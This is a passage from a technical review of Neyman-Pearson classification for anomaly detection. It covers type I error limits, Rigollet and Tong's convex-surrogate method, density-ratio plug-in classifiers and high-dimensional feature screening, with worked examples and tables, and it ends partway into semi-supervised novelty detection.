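These results cover the two errors separately, so they don't determine which of two classifiers is better. Scott's score combines the errors by taking the type II error and adding κ times any excess of the type I error over the limit, with κ = 1/α. If κ is too small, a classifier that exceeds the limit can score better than the oracle. The smallest safe value is the likelihood-ratio cut-off C, which is unknown in practice. However, C can't exceed 1/α, because the oracle's ROC curve gets flatter from left to right and detection can't exceed 100%. In the running example C is 3.6 and 1/α is 20, so the recommended κ is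 more than five times as large as it needs to be.

Putting test-set error rates into the formula gives an estimate of the score. For confidence intervals based on a normal approximation, Scott's rule of thumb is to use at least 5/α test cases from the normal class, or 100 for a 5% limit. The score also works for detectors trained without anomalies if a reference measure, such as the volume of the unflagged region, replaces the type II error.

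Scott also generalises the constraint, allowing an empirical type I error of up to α + νt, where t is the deviation calculated earlier and the user chooses ν ≥ −1. Cannon and colleagues' procedure has ν = 1. The guaranteed bound on population type I error is α + (1 + ν)t, which equals α when ν = −1, making the limit strict. This variant is an exception to Tong and colleagues' description of the work of this period as relaxing the limit throughout.

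A candidate is sure to pass the empirical test only if its population type I error is at most α − (1 − ν)t, so the learned classifier is compared only with candidates that meet this limit. The table applies the limit to the running example with 1,000 closely spaced thresholds and 10,000 normal cases.

| ν | Type I error allowed in the sample | Type I error guaranteed | Typical type II error | Type I limit of the comparison classifier | Its type II error |
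|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.3% | 9.6% | 29% | 5% | 36% |
| 0 | 5.0% | 7.3% | 36% | 2.7% | 47% |
| −1 | 2.7% | 5.0% | 47% | 0.4% | 74% |

With ν = −1, the theory guarantees a type II error close to that of a classifier that misses 74% of anomalies, though the typical result is much better. On Scott's recommended score, where lower is better, the strict version gets about 0.47 and the fully relaxed one 0.75, because the recommended weight κ adds 0.46 for the relaxed version's 2.3-point excess in type I error. With κ at its smallest safe value of 3.6, the relaxed version scores 0.38, which is better than the strict version.

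### How fast the excess type II error can shrink

The bounds so far are upper bounds, so a better procedure might improve on them. Kalan and Kpotufe study the minimax rate, which is what the best possible procedure can achieve for a given set of candidates on the worst pair of distributions. They measure it by the expected excess type II error over the best candidate, as a function of the number n of sampled anomalies. They assume α is below one half and ignore logarithmic factors.

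The analysis first assumes that class 0 is fully known. The answer then depends on whether the set of classifiers separates three points. It does if there are points x₀, x₁ and x₂ such that, of the three, one classifier in the set flags only x₁ and another flags only x₂.

Suppose one machine monitor flags overheating and another flags strong vibration, both ignore ordinary readings, and the limit allows only one of them to be used. The two monitors separate three points, namely an overheating reading, a strong-vibration reading and an ordinary one. To choose between them, the learner has to estimate which catches more anomalies, and with n sampled anomalies the error in that estimate is of order 1/√n. If the first monitor catches 40% of anomalies and the second catches another 45%, a learner with 100 sampled anomalies picks the worse monitor about 29% of the time. For sets of classifiers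 that separate three points, the minimax rate is √(V/n), where V is the VC dimension. Earlier work had upper bounds of about this order, and Kalan and Kpotufe prove the first matching lower bound.

Thresholds on a single score don't separate three points. Of any two thresholds, the lower one flags everything that the higher one flags, so it catches at least as many anomalies. The learner should therefore take the lowest threshold that the limit permits. In the running example this threshold is 1.645, and it gives zero excess type II error without any anomalies to learn from.

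Sometimes there is no lowest permitted threshold. For example, if half of the normal cases score exactly 1.645, the rest follow N(0,1), and the limit is 2.5%, then every threshold above 1.645 meets the limit, but 1.645 itself would flag more than half of normal cases. However close to 1.645 the learner sets the threshold, some anomalies could still lie between the two. The minimax rate is then V/n, which is faster than √(V/n), because the learner only has to detect whether a region contains any anomalies. If a region holds 5% of the anomalies, the chance that 100 sampled anomalies all fall outside it is 0.6%.

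Any set with a VC dimension of at least 3 separates three points, by the definition of shattering. Some sets of dimension 1 or 2 also do, such as the classifiers that each flag exactly one point, which have dimension 1. The fast rates therefore apply only to a narrow group of sets, and even straight lines in two features fall outside it. Thresholds on a fixed score fall inside it, which is one reason to treat setting a threshold as easier than learning the score.

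When class 0 is known only through a sample, Kalan and Kpotufe require the learned classifier's type I error to be at most α + ε₀ with probability at least 1 − δ₀. This takes at most on the order of (V + ln(1/δ₀))/ε₀² class 0 examples, up to logarithmic factors. In the worst case, the margin ε₀ doesn't make the problem easier, because for some class 0 distributions no candidate classifier has a type I error between α and α + ε₀. The three-points condition still separates the slow rate from the faster ones.

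The relaxed limit does change the condition that separates zero excess from V/n. The learner can no longer be sure that the population has a lowest permitted threshold corresponding to the lowest one the sample permits. For zero excess with probability at least 1 − δ₀, every class 0 distribution on finitely many points must now have a best-placed candidate, meaning a permitted candidate that flags everything the other permitted candidates flag. Thresholds on whole-number scores meet this condition, but thresholds on a continuous scale don't. For example, if 94% of normal cases score 1, 1% score 2 and 5% score 3, a relaxed limit of 7% permits every threshold above 1, so again there is no lowest permitted threshold on a continuous scale.

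### The case against relaxing, and the reply

The running example supports the objection that users should get the limit they chose. A user who asks for a type I error of at most 5% will get around 7.3%, and a proof that it is unlikely to exceed 9.6% does little to help them.

The margin allows a guarantee on type II error for every pair of distributions. Kalan and Kpotufe's upper bounds with sampled normal data depend on it. Rigollet and Tong proved that minimising empirical error under a strict limit cannot provide the same guarantee, because for some distributions the excess type II error does not converge to zero.

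The strength of this reply depends on the candidates available just below the limit. If there is a gap in their type I errors there, enforcing the limit strictly can leave the learner with a much worse classifier. If the errors vary smoothly, as they do for the thresholds in the running example, the increase in missed anomalies shrinks as the sample grows. With a million normal cases, Scott's strict variant allows 4.77% false alarms in the sample and typically misses about 37% of anomalies, compared with 36% for the oracle, so a user with a smooth score and that much normal data loses very little by refusing the margin. With 10,000 normal cases the strict variant misses 47%, but much of that loss comes from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, which are more conservative than necessary for a threshold on a fixed score.

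## Enforcing a strict limit with a convex loss

Rigollet and Tong showed in *Neyman-Pearson Classification, Convexity and Stochastic Constraints* (2011) that a strict limit on the type I error can lead to a poor type II error, even with only two classifiers and one feature. Their solution, motivated by anomaly detection, keeps the strict limit but replaces the count of errors with a convex loss.

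### A jump at the limit

In their example, the feature x is uniform between 0 and 1 in both classes. One base classifier gives every case a score of −1, so it flags nothing. The other gives +1 to cases with x up to α and −1 to the rest. The learner can mix the two, with weight λ on the first and 1 − λ on the second, and flags a case when the mixed score is at least 0. The mixed score is −1 for x above α and 1 − 2λ for the rest, which is at least 0 only when λ is at most one half.

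| Weight on the classifier that never flags | Type I error | Type II error |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1/2 | α | 1 − α |
| Above 1/2 | 0 | 1 |

With a 5% limit, the best permitted mixture catches 5% of anomalies. A mixture with a type I error strictly below 5% catches none, so its excess type II error is 5 percentage points. More data cannot reduce this, because even someone who knew both distributions would never flag anything if they aimed for 4.99%.

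A learner that requires an empirical type I error below α has the same problem, because it must reject the second classifier whenever at least a fraction α of the sampled normal cases fall in the flagged region. Rigollet and Tong prove that for any α up to one half, the probability of rejection is at least the smaller of α and 1/4 at every sample size. With 500 normal cases and a 5% limit, the probability is about 53%, and a tighter constraint on the empirical error raises it.

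No rule for choosing between these mixtures avoids the problem. If slightly more of class 0 lay in the flagged region, the second classifier would exceed the limit, and no finite sample would be enough to detect the difference reliably. A procedure that keeps the strict limit with probability 1 − δ under every distribution therefore has at most probability δ of picking a mixture that flags anything, even in the original example.

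The loss is only five points in this example, where the two classes can't be told apart, but it can be much larger. If all the anomalies had x at or below α, the second classifier would catch every one of them, while a learner kept strictly below the limit would still catch none.

### A loss that changes gradually

The trouble comes from the jump in type I error, from α to 0, as λ passes one half. A convex surrogate removes the jump by charging each case a loss φ that varies continuously with its score. Rigollet and Tong require φ to be convex, continuous and non-decreasing, with φ(0) = 1. They give three examples:

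- hinge loss: φ(z) = max(0, 1 + z)
- logit loss: φ(z) = log₂(1 + e^z)
- exponential loss: φ(z) = e^z

The surrogate type I error is the average of φ(h(x)) over normal cases, where h(x) is the score. The surrogate type II error is the average of φ(−h(x)) over anomalies. A flagged normal case has a score of at least 0, so its loss is at least 1, and no loss is negative. The surrogate type I error is therefore at least as large as the true type I error, so a classifier that keeps the surrogate below α also keeps the true error below α.

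Convexity also makes the problem solvable in practice. Counting errors leads to an intractable combinatorial problem, as Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe (2025) note in *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection*, while standard software can minimise a convex function under a convex constraint. Optimisation researchers also use the convex version to test their algorithms. However, a limit on the loss does not set the same limit on type I error. One test problem in *Accelerated Prox-Level Methods for Unknown Piecewise-Smooth Optimization II* (2026) limits the average logistic loss of one class to 0.5. Each misclassified case has a loss of at least 0.69, so the limit allows an error rate of up to 72% on that class's training cases.

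Rigollet and Tong start from M base classifiers with scores between −1 and 1, such as rules that each put a threshold on one feature. The candidates are all the weighted votes, meaning averages of the M scores with non-negative weights that sum to 1. Han, Chen and Sun had already combined convex losses with a relaxed limit in 2008. Rigollet and Tong tighten the constraint instead:

minimise the empirical surrogate type II error

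subject to: empirical surrogate type I error ≤ α − κ/√n₀

where n₀ is the number of normal cases and

κ = 4√2 × L × √ln(2M/δ)

L is the steepest slope of φ over the range of scores, which is 1 for the hinge loss. (This κ is unrelated to the penalty weight in Scott's score.)

The type I guarantee follows from uniform convergence. With probability at least 1 − δ, the empirical and population surrogate type I errors differ by at most κ/√n₀ simultaneously for all weighted votes. Any vote that passes the tightened test, however the learner found it, then has a population surrogate type I error of at most α, and so a true type I error of at most α.

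There are infinitely many weighted votes, but the margin depends only on the number of base classifiers, M. The proof bounds the largest deviation using an average of the cases' scores, each multiplied by a random sign. The absolute value of that average is a convex function of the weights, so it is largest when a single base classifier has all the weight. A union bound over the M base classifiers therefore covers every vote. With the hinge loss, the margin is four times what Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound would give for the base classifiers alone.

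### Why tightening costs little

Tightening the constraint removes some candidates, and in the two-classifier example it removed the only useful ones. Rigollet and Tong prove that the surrogate type II error cannot jump in this way. Suppose some vote has a surrogate type I error of at most α − ν₀. Tightening the limit from α to α − ν, with ν smaller than ν₀, then raises the lowest achievable surrogate type II error by at most

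φ(1) × ν / (ν₀ − ν)

The lowest achievable surrogate type II error falls as the limit rises, because a looser limit allows more votes. Plotted against the limit, it is also a convex curve. If we average the weights of the best votes at two limits, the convex loss ensures that the new vote's surrogate errors are no higher than the averages of the two votes' errors, so the curve can't rise above the straight line between the two points. A falling convex curve is steepest at its left end. Between α − ν₀ and α − ν it can drop by at most φ(1), the largest possible loss, so its average steepness there is at most φ(1)/(ν₀ − ν). It is no steeper further right, so lowering the limit from α to α − ν raises the lowest achievable surrogate type II error by at most νφ(1)/(ν₀ − ν).

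With the hinge loss, the two-classifier example has a surrogate type I error of 2α(1 − λ) and a surrogate type II error of 2(1 − α) + 2αλ. Both change smoothly with λ. If α is 5%, tightening the limit by one percentage point raises the best surrogate type II error only from 1.95 to 1.96. The true type II error still jumps from 95% to 100%, because the learned classifier then flags nothing.

The argument needs a set of candidates that contains every average of its members. Kalan, Neugut and colleagues (2025), in *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift*, point out that neural networks with a fixed architecture generally don't form such a set, since averaging two networks usually doesn't produce another of the same size. They suggest using the set of all weighted averages of the networks, which has the same complexity by the measure in their bounds.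 Their own guarantee again uses a relaxed limit.

### The bound on type II error

Let s be the gap between α and the lowest surrogate type I error that any vote can reach. Rigollet and Tong assume that s is positive and that there are at least (4κ/s)² normal cases. With n₁ anomalies, the following then holds with probability at least 1 − 2δ, together with the type I guarantee:

excess surrogate type II error ≤ 4φ(1)κ / (s√n₀) + 2κ/√n₁

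The excess is relative to the best weighted vote whose surrogate type I error is at most α. The first term covers the increase in type II error from tightening the limit. Every vote with a population surrogate type I error of at most α − 2κ/√n₀ passes the empirical test, so the learner does at least as well as if the limit had been tightened by 2κ/√n₀. The condition on n₀ keeps this tightening below half of s. The second term covers the error in estimating type II error from a sample of anomalies.

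A user can check the assumption that s is positive by looking for a vote that passes an even tighter empirical test. With the hinge loss, it is enough to include a base classifier that never flags, because its surrogate type I error is zero and s then equals α. The two samples don't have to be independent. Rigollet and Tong also prove a version for cases that arrive at random, where the class sizes are not fixed beforehand.

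In 2024, Kalan and Kpotufe still described the strict limit with an unknown class 0 distribution as the less-studied case. Their lower bounds for counted errors, which are of order 1/√n₁ for most sets of classifiers, also apply to this case.

### How much data the guarantees need

With the hinge loss, ten base classifiers and a δ of 5%, ln(2M/δ) = ln 400 ≈ 5.99 and κ ≈ 13.8. If α is 5%, the tightened limit α − κ/√n₀ is negative until n₀, the number of normal cases, reaches about 76,700. Until then the procedure returns no classifier, because the loss can't be negative. The type II bound needs 16 times as many normal cases, or about 1.2 million, even when s takes its largest possible value of 5%.

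| Normal cases | Surrogate type I error allowed in the sample | First term of the type II bound |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.62% | no guarantee |
| 1.23 million | 3.75% | 2.0 |
| 10 million | 4.56% | 0.70 |
| 100 million | 4.86% | 0.22 |
| 1 billion | 4.96% | 0.07 |

At the smallest sample size where the guarantee applies, the bound is 2.0, which rules nothing out because the hinge loss on these scores ranges from 0 to 2. Reducing the first term to 0.1 takes about 490 million normal cases, and reducing the second to 0.1 takes about 76,700 anomalies.

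The number of base classifiers has much less effect on how many normal cases are needed. The constraint becomes feasible at about 136,000 normal cases with 1,000 base classifiers, and at about 224,000 with a million. When the score is already fixed and only the threshold has to be set, 59 held-out normal cases can be enough for the same α and δ.

The other two losses cannot meet a 5% limit on scores between −1 and 1, because the exponential loss never falls below 0.37 there and the logit loss never falls below 0.45. Rigollet and Tong also consider scores between −B and B, which multiplies κ by B and may increase L. With the best choice of B, the constraint becomes feasible at about 6 million normal cases for the logit loss and 6.5 billion for the exponential loss.

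These figures come from worst-case bounds, and typical errors are much smaller. Huang simulated linear classifiers on three biomarkers, with 500 diseased patients as class 0 and 500 healthy controls, and minimised empirical error under a 5% limit with no tightening. In the simplest scenario, the average type I error was 6%, one percentage point over the limit. By comparison, κ/√n₀ is 62 percentage points for 500 normal cases and ten base classifiers. Huang measured average error and used different candidate classifiers, but these differences explain little of the gap.

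### Conservative twice over

The method is conservative in two ways. It includes a margin of κ/√n₀ to allow for an unlucky sample, and this margin shrinks as the sample grows. It also uses a convex surrogate that overestimates the type I error regardless of sample size.

The overstatement is easy to calculate for the hinge loss when base classifiers output only −1 or +1. Their weighted vote then has a score z between −1 and 1, where the hinge loss equals 1 + z. The vote's surrogate type I error is therefore twice the weighted average of its base classifiers' type I errors, so limiting the surrogate error to 5% limits that average to 2.5%.

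Suppose the base classifiers are 1,000 closely spaced thresholds on the score in the running example, and anomalies are plentiful. With unlimited data, the procedure sets its threshold at about 1.96, where type I error is 2.5%. It then misses 48% of anomalies, while the oracle misses 36%. The table compares the procedure with Scott's strict variant, which counts errors and subtracts a margin from the limit.

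| Normal cases | Anomalies missed, hinge loss | Anomalies missed, strict count |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | no feasible classifier | 47% |
| 100,000 | no feasible classifier | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 56% | 37% |
| Unlimited | 48% | 36% |

Counting is easy here because there is only one score to search. With many features, counting soon becomes intractable, which gives the convex method a computational advantage.

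The hinge loss is linear for scores between −1 and 1, which limits what a weighted vote can add. Minimising a linear function of the weights under one linear constraint always has a solution that uses at most two base classifiers. If their weights differ, the heavier one decides every case, so the vote gives the same answers as that classifier alone. Doubling the range of scores, to between −2 and 2, makes the hinge loss flat for normal cases on which at least three quarters of the weight votes against flagging. A vote can then benefit from combining many base classifiers, but κ doubles, and the constraint needs four times as many normal cases to become feasible.

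Rigollet and Tong acknowledge that their optimality result concerns the surrogate. Rigollet and Tong's preprint had promised a type II error close to the minimum possible, but the abstract of the published version makes this promise only for the surrogate type II error. To connect the two, they prove that a classifier's excess type II error is at most its surrogate type II error minus the lowest surrogate type II error among all classifiers whose true type I error is at most α. They split this difference into three parts:

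- the estimation error, which shrinks as the samples grow
- the cost of restricting scores to a bounded range, which is zero for the hinge loss once B is at least 1
- the cost of limiting the surrogate type I error and of using only weighted votes, which more data cannot reduce

In the running example with unlimited data, only the last part remains. It equals 0.61, while the true excess is 0.12. Rigollet and Tong regard some such excess as unavoidable for anyone who insists on the strict limit. That is true in their two-classifier example, but in the running example the 0.12 excess comes from the surrogate, since counting errors instead avoids it given enough data.

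Their paper reports no experiments, and later work has kept the convex loss but dropped the surrogate limit. For outlier detection, Kalan and colleagues train small neural networks with the exponential loss but check the type I error by counting errors. They increase the weight on normal cases when the network flags too many of them and reduce it when the network flags too few, until the empirical type I error is within half a percentage point of 5%. This makes good use of 4,000 normal cases but gives up the strict guarantee.

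### Chance-constrained optimisation

Engineers had met a similar problem in chance-constrained optimisation, where a decision must satisfy a requirement with a given probability. A power company might look for the cheapest set of plants that covers demand with probability at least 95%. In general form, the problem is

minimise f(λ) subject to P(F(λ, ξ) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − α

where λ is the decision, f its cost and ξ a random quantity such as demand. In Neyman-Pearson classification, λ is the set of weights, ξ is a random normal case, F is its score and f is the type II error. Setting α to zero gives robust optimisation, where the requirement must hold in every case.

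The decisions that satisfy a chance constraint often don't form a convex set, which makes the problem hard to solve. Calafiore and Campi's scenario approach (2006) draws a sample of ξ and requires F(λ, ξ) ≤ 0 for every draw. Under certain conditions, a large enough sample ensures that the solution satisfies the original constraint with probability 1 − δ. The approach needs no assumption about the distribution of ξ, but Calafiore and Campi did not bound how much worse the solution's objective value can be than the optimum.

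For a detector, the scenario approach allows no false alarms in the sample. In the running example, this puts the threshold at the highest normal score. The detector typically misses about 60% of anomalies with 59 normal cases and about 88% with 1,000, because the highest score rises as the sample grows. Rigollet and Tong think it very unlikely that anyone could bound the extra missed anomalies well, given their two-classifier example.

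Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006) instead replaced the probability of breaking the requirement with the expected value of a convex loss. This expected value is at least as large as the probability, so any decision that satisfies the new constraint also satisfies the original one. But their analysis assumes that the user knows enough about the distribution of ξ to compute certain expectations, while someone training a detector has only a sample.

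Rigollet and Tong combine the two ideas by estimating the expected loss from a sample and subtracting κ/√n from the limit. Their solution satisfies the original chance constraint, and its objective value exceeds the optimum of the convex problem by at most 4φ(1)κ/(s√n), both with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The bound has no term for anomalies because the objective function f is known. The result applies only when F is a weighted average of known functions with values between −1 and 1. Rigollet and Tong expect that other proofs could easily relax the restriction on the weights, but consider the form of F essential to their argument.

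## Estimating density ratios to detect anomalies

People with plenty of normal data and few anomalies often model only the normal data. They estimate the density p₀ of the normal data and flag cases where the estimate is low, because they expect anomalies where normal cases are rare. If normal cases have N(0,1) scores and the limit is 5%, this rule flags every score below −1.96 or above 1.96.

The formal version of the rule uses a minimum-volume set. Among all regions that hold at least 95% of normal cases, it is the one with the smallest volume (length on a line, area in a plane), and the detector flags everything outside it. Tong and colleagues compare this with the Neyman-Pearson problem. Write G for the region that a detector leaves unflagged:

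minimum-volume set: minimise volume(G) subject to P₀(G) ≥ 1 − α

Neyman-Pearson: minimise P₁(G) subject to P₀(G) ≥ 1 − α

Here P₁(G) is the share of anomalies that fall in G, which is the type II error. The two problems have the same constraints, but the minimum-volume problem replaces the unknown distribution of anomalies with a measure the user picks. Picking volume amounts to assuming that anomalies are spread evenly.

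### When low density is the wrong signal

Suppose the normal scores follow N(0,1) and the anomalies cluster around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A score of 1 is ordinary for a normal case. The low-density rule flags only scores beyond ±1.96, and the nearer cut-off is 9.6 of the anomalies' standard deviations above their mean, so the rule catches practically none of them. Flagging 5% of cases at random would have the same type I error and catch about 5% of the anomalies.

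The likelihood ratio L(x) = p₁(x)/p₀(x) peaks at about 16.6 near a score of 1.01 and falls on both sides. With a 5% limit on type I error, the oracle flags scores from about 0.91 to 1.11, where the ratio exceeds 9.7. This range contains 5% of normal cases and 70% of anomalies.

How much the low-density rule loses depends on where the anomalies lie:

| Distribution of anomalies | Caught by low-density rule | Caught by oracle |
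|---|---|---|
| Uniform between −5 and 5 | 61% | 61% |
| Bell curve, mean 0, standard deviation 3 | 51% | 51% |
| Bell curve, mean 2, standard deviation 1 | 52% | 64% |
| Bell curve, mean 1, standard deviation 0.1 | practically none | 70% |

If anomalies are uniformly distributed, p₁ is constant and L(x) is highest where p₀(x) is lowest, so low density is the right criterion. Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010) observe in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* that most work on novelty detection implicitly assumes uniformity. Uniformity is not necessary, as the second row of the table shows. The criterion also works whenever the likelihood ratio rises as the normal density falls.

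Volume also depends on the units of measurement. If an engineer replaces each reading with its percentile among normal readings, the density of normal readings becomes flat, so no region has low density. The anomalies are still just as detectable, because the change of units multiplies the normal and anomalous densities by the same factor at each point, which doesn't change their ratio.

### The plug-in classifier

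Tong therefore estimates the ratio itself. A plug-in classifier puts estimates of p₀ and p₁ into the Neyman-Pearson lemma's rule. Tong uses kernel density estimates, which place a small bump on each sampled case and average the bumps:

p̂(x) = [1/(nh^d)] × Σ K((Xᵢ − x)/h)

K is the shape of the bump, h is its width (the bandwidth), d is the number of features and n is the number of cases. The classifier flags x when p̂₁(x)/p̂₀(x) is at least a threshold Ĉ.

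Tong first supposes that p₀ is known, so that only p₁ needs estimating. The learner can then calculate which threshold satisfies

P₀(p̂₁(X)/p₀(X) ≥ Ĉ) = α

and the type I error equals α for every training sample, however poor the estimate of p₁. (The calculation assumes that such a threshold exists, which ties in the ratio can prevent.) A poor estimate only costs missed anomalies, and sometimes few of those. In the narrow-band example, a Gaussian kernel with a bandwidth of 0.1 makes the estimated anomaly curve about 40% too wide, even with unlimited anomalies to learn from. But the limit still fixes the width of the flagged band, and its centre barely moves, so the detector still catches 70%. With a bandwidth of 0.3 the band shifts to the right and the detector catches 51%.

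When p₀ is unknown, Tong splits the normal sample into two halves of n₀ cases each. One half goes into p̂₀. The learner scores the other half with the finished ratio and takes the smallest threshold that flags at most a fraction α − d₀ of it, where

d₀ = 2√[2(ln(2en₀) + ln(2/δ))/n₀]

This margin comes from a VC inequality for thresholds on a single score. The type I error is then at most α with probability at least 1 − δ, again however bad the density estimates are.

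The method needs a large sample. For a limit and a tolerance of 5% each, α − d₀ is negative until the second half has about 52,000 normal cases. With a million, the classifier may flag at most 3.8% of them. The bound is this conservative mostly because of the constants in the VC inequality. The Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, which is sharper for thresholds, would reduce the 52,000 to about 740.

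### What the type II bound assumes

The excess type II error of any classifier that doesn't randomise splits exactly into two parts:

excess = C × (α − type I error) + ∫ |L(x) − C| p₀(x) dx

The integral is over the points that the classifier and the oracle classify differently. The first term is the gap between the type I error limit and the classifier's type I error, multiplied by the Lagrange multiplier on the type I error constraint. In the running example, a detector with the correct density ratio and a 4% type I error misses 4.0 percentage points more anomalies than the oracle. The first term accounts for 3.6 of those points and the integral for 0.4.

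To bound both parts, Tong makes three kinds of assumption.

Smoothness lets a kernel estimate get close to the density everywhere. For β up to 1, a density is smooth of order β if

|p(x) − p(y)| ≤ A|x − y|^β

for some constant A. For larger β, the density must have derivatives, and the same bound applies to the error of its Taylor approximation. Tong also requires features confined to a bounded box, with p₀ above some positive constant throughout it. Bell curves meet this requirement only if someone cuts off their tails.

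The margin condition says that few normal cases have a likelihood ratio close to the cut-off:

P₀(|L(X) − C| ≤ t) ≤ A₀t^γ

A small error in the estimated ratio can change the decision only for points near the cut-off, so a larger γ makes the problem easier.

The detection condition says that there are enough normal cases near the cut-off, on each side of it. For small t,

P₀(C − t ≤ L(X) ≤ C) ≥ A₁t^ρ and P₀(C ≤ L(X) ≤ C + t) ≥ A₁t^ρ

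The learner needs these cases to locate the cut-off, which ordinary classification doesn't have to estimate. One condition limits the share of normal cases near the cut-off and the other requires a minimum share, so ρ can't be smaller than γ. In the running example both exponents are 1, since a range of ratios of small width t next to the cut-off contains a fraction of about 0.014t of the normal cases.

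With n₁ anomalies, Tong's bound on the excess type II error is a constant times

(ln n₀/n₀)^a + (ln n₁/n₁)^b

where b = β(1 + γ)/(2β + d) and a is the smallest of 1/2, (1 + γ)/(2ρ) and b. It holds with probability at least 1 − 3δ. The factor 1 + γ appears because the misjudged points are both few (at most of order t^γ) and cheap to misjudge (at most t each).

The number of features d has the worst effect. If β = 2, γ = ρ = 1 and we ignore the logarithms, halving the anomaly term takes 2.4 times as many anomalies with one feature, 11 times as many with ten and 67 million times as many with a hundred.

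Anomaly detectors usually have far more normal cases than anomalies. As n₀ grows, the first term vanishes and the bound becomes the one for a known normal density. With one feature and the same exponents, reaching that bound takes n₀ of about n₁^1.6, or roughly 1,600 normal cases for 100 anomalies, also ignoring constants. With ten features, it takes only as many normal cases as anomalies. More normal data hardly improve the bound after that, because the number of anomalies limits the classifier.

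*Neyman-Pearson Classification under High-Dimensional Settings* (Zhao, Feng and colleagues, 2015) requires only the upper half of the detection condition, but argues that some such condition is necessary. According to its argument, if no normal case has a ratio between C and C + t, the learner can't use normal data to decide where in that gap to put the threshold, and anomalies inside the gap might go undetected. But the density of anomalies at any point is L(x) times the normal density, and the paper also assumes that this ratio is bounded. A gap without normal cases therefore contains no anomalies either, so the threshold's position within it makes no difference.

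In fact a weaker bound needs neither condition. Let T be the largest error in the estimated ratio and α′ the classifier's type I error, with α′ ≤ α. Then

excess type II error ≤ 2αT + (α − α′)/α

We can see why by shrinking the oracle's flagged region to the points with the highest true ratios, until it holds only a fraction α′ of normal cases. This loses at most a share (α − α′)/α of the anomalies it caught. The classifier flags the points with the highest estimated ratios, so it catches at least as many anomalies as the shrunken region when both catches are calculated with the estimated ratio. Using the true ratio instead changes each catch by at most αT. The excess therefore shrinks whenever the estimated ratio converges and the type I error approaches α. The margin and detection conditions affect only how fast it shrinks.

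This doesn't contradict Rigollet and Tong's negative result, which depends on a gap in the candidates' type I errors just below the limit. A plug-in classifier can put its threshold anywhere, so there is no such gap if its estimated ratio varies continuously. Tong declines to conclude from this that the plug-in approach is better, because it restricts the distributions, whereas minimising empirical error restricts the candidates.

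Tong also gives a version for a labeled sample that mixes normal cases and anomalies. It estimates the probability that a case is an anomaly by a weighted average of the labels of nearby cases, and sets the threshold on a separate normal sample. The bound has almost the same form. This version doesn't have to split the separate normal sample, because it uses none of it to estimate the probability.

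### Many features

A gene expression profile can have 10,000 features, far beyond the reach of a kernel estimate of the joint density. Zhao and colleagues assume that the features are independent within each class (the naive Bayes assumption). The ratio is then a product of one-dimensional ratios:

L(x) = [p₁₁(x₁)/p₀₁(x₁)] × … × [p₁d(x_d)/p₀d(x_d)]

where p₁ⱼ and p₀ⱼ are the densities of feature j in the two classes. Each factor needs only a one-dimensional estimate. The procedure has three steps, each with its own part of the class 0 data:

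1. Screen the features, keeping those whose distributions differ clearly between the classes.
2. Estimate the ratio for each remaining feature and multiply.
3. Set the threshold from the ranked scores of held-out class 0 cases.

One version of the procedure screens features by comparing each feature's cumulative distributions in the two classes, then uses kernel density estimates in the second step. The other screens by differences in means, then fits normal distributions with equal variances in both classes. Zhao and colleagues set the screening threshold by shuffling the class labels. They keep the features whose difference exceeds 95% of the differences computed with shuffled labels, so about 5% of useless features remain.

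For the kernel version, they prove a strict limit on type I error and a type II bound in which the exponent for density estimation is β(1 + γ)/(2β + 1), the same as for a single feature. The number of useful features, s, enters the bound as a factor s^(1+γ). The total number of features affects only the sample size that screening requires, and only logarithmically. If each useful feature's cumulative distributions in the two classes differ by at least 0.3 at some point, screening finds exactly the useful features with probability 95%, given about 1,000 cases per class for 1,000 features or about 1,200 per class for 10,000. With the type I error limit and the tolerance both set at 5%, their formula gives a usable threshold from 108 held-out cases, compared with 52,000 for Tong's, although the type II bound assumes at least 1,600.

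This approach assumes that the features are independent. If they aren't, the product converges to something other than the likelihood ratio, and more data won't eliminate the excess type II error. The type I guarantee still holds because it doesn't depend on how the score is computed.

In one simulation, class 0 followed a standard bell curve in every feature. Class 1 formed two tight clusters on opposite sides of the class 0 centre, with the same mean and variance as class 0 in each of the ten useful features. The oracle missed 2.7% of class 1. With 100 features and 400 cases per class, screening by means left out 9.4 of the ten useful features on average, and the bell-curve version did no better than flagging 5% of cases at random. Screening by cumulative distributions left out 2.3 on average, and the kernel version performed well. When both classes followed bell curves with different means,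 the bell-curve version had a lower type II error than the kernel version.

Zhao and colleagues also tested the procedure on real data, using 1,000 random splits of each dataset and a 5% limit on type I error. In the mutant p53 protein data, which had 5,407 features, class 0 was the active proteins, so a type I error was a missed active protein. In the email data, which had 57 real features and 5,000 noise features, class 0 was legitimate messages.

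| Method | p53, type I | p53, type II | Email, type I | Email, type II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' procedure | 1.9% | 46.1% | 1.9% | 43.9% |
| Penalised logistic regression | 16.2% | 1.0% | 6.4% | 13.3% |
| Naive Bayes | 5.6% | 45.8% | 44.4% | 5.4% |
| Support vector machine | 48.4% | 0.4% | 20.3% | 23.5% |

They used the bell-curve version for the proteins and the kernel version for email. Only their procedure kept the average type I error under 5% on both data sets. The type II errors are harder to interpret because the other methods used their usual thresholds. Logistic regression missed 13.3% of spam at a false-alarm rate of 6.4%, so its score may well separate the email classes better than a product of independent ratios. Choosing a threshold for that score on held-out data would have tested this.

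Small class 0 samples explain some of the missed cases. Each training set had 100 active proteins, and 50 of them were used to set the threshold. Their formula requires more than 50, so they used the highest of the 50 scores instead, which gives an average type I error of 1/51, or 2.0%. In the neuroblastoma comparison, their bell-curve version classed 76% of low-risk patients as high-risk, but only 21 high-risk patients were held out. The highest of 21 scores gives a type I error above 5% with probability 34%, so that comparison had no guarantee at the usual tolerance, despite its low average error of 3.8%.

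### Detection without labelled anomalies

Often nobody has labelled any anomalies, but a large unlabelled sample is available, such as last month's transactions, and some of its cases are probably anomalies. Scott and Blanchard (2009), in *Novelty detection*, and then Blanchard and colleagues in the fuller version, showed that this is enough to aim for the same oracle. If a share π of the mix is anomalies, its density is

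p_mix(x) = (1 − π)p₀(x) + πp₁(x)

and dividing by p₀(x) gives

p_mix(x)/p₀(x) = (1 − π) + πL(x)

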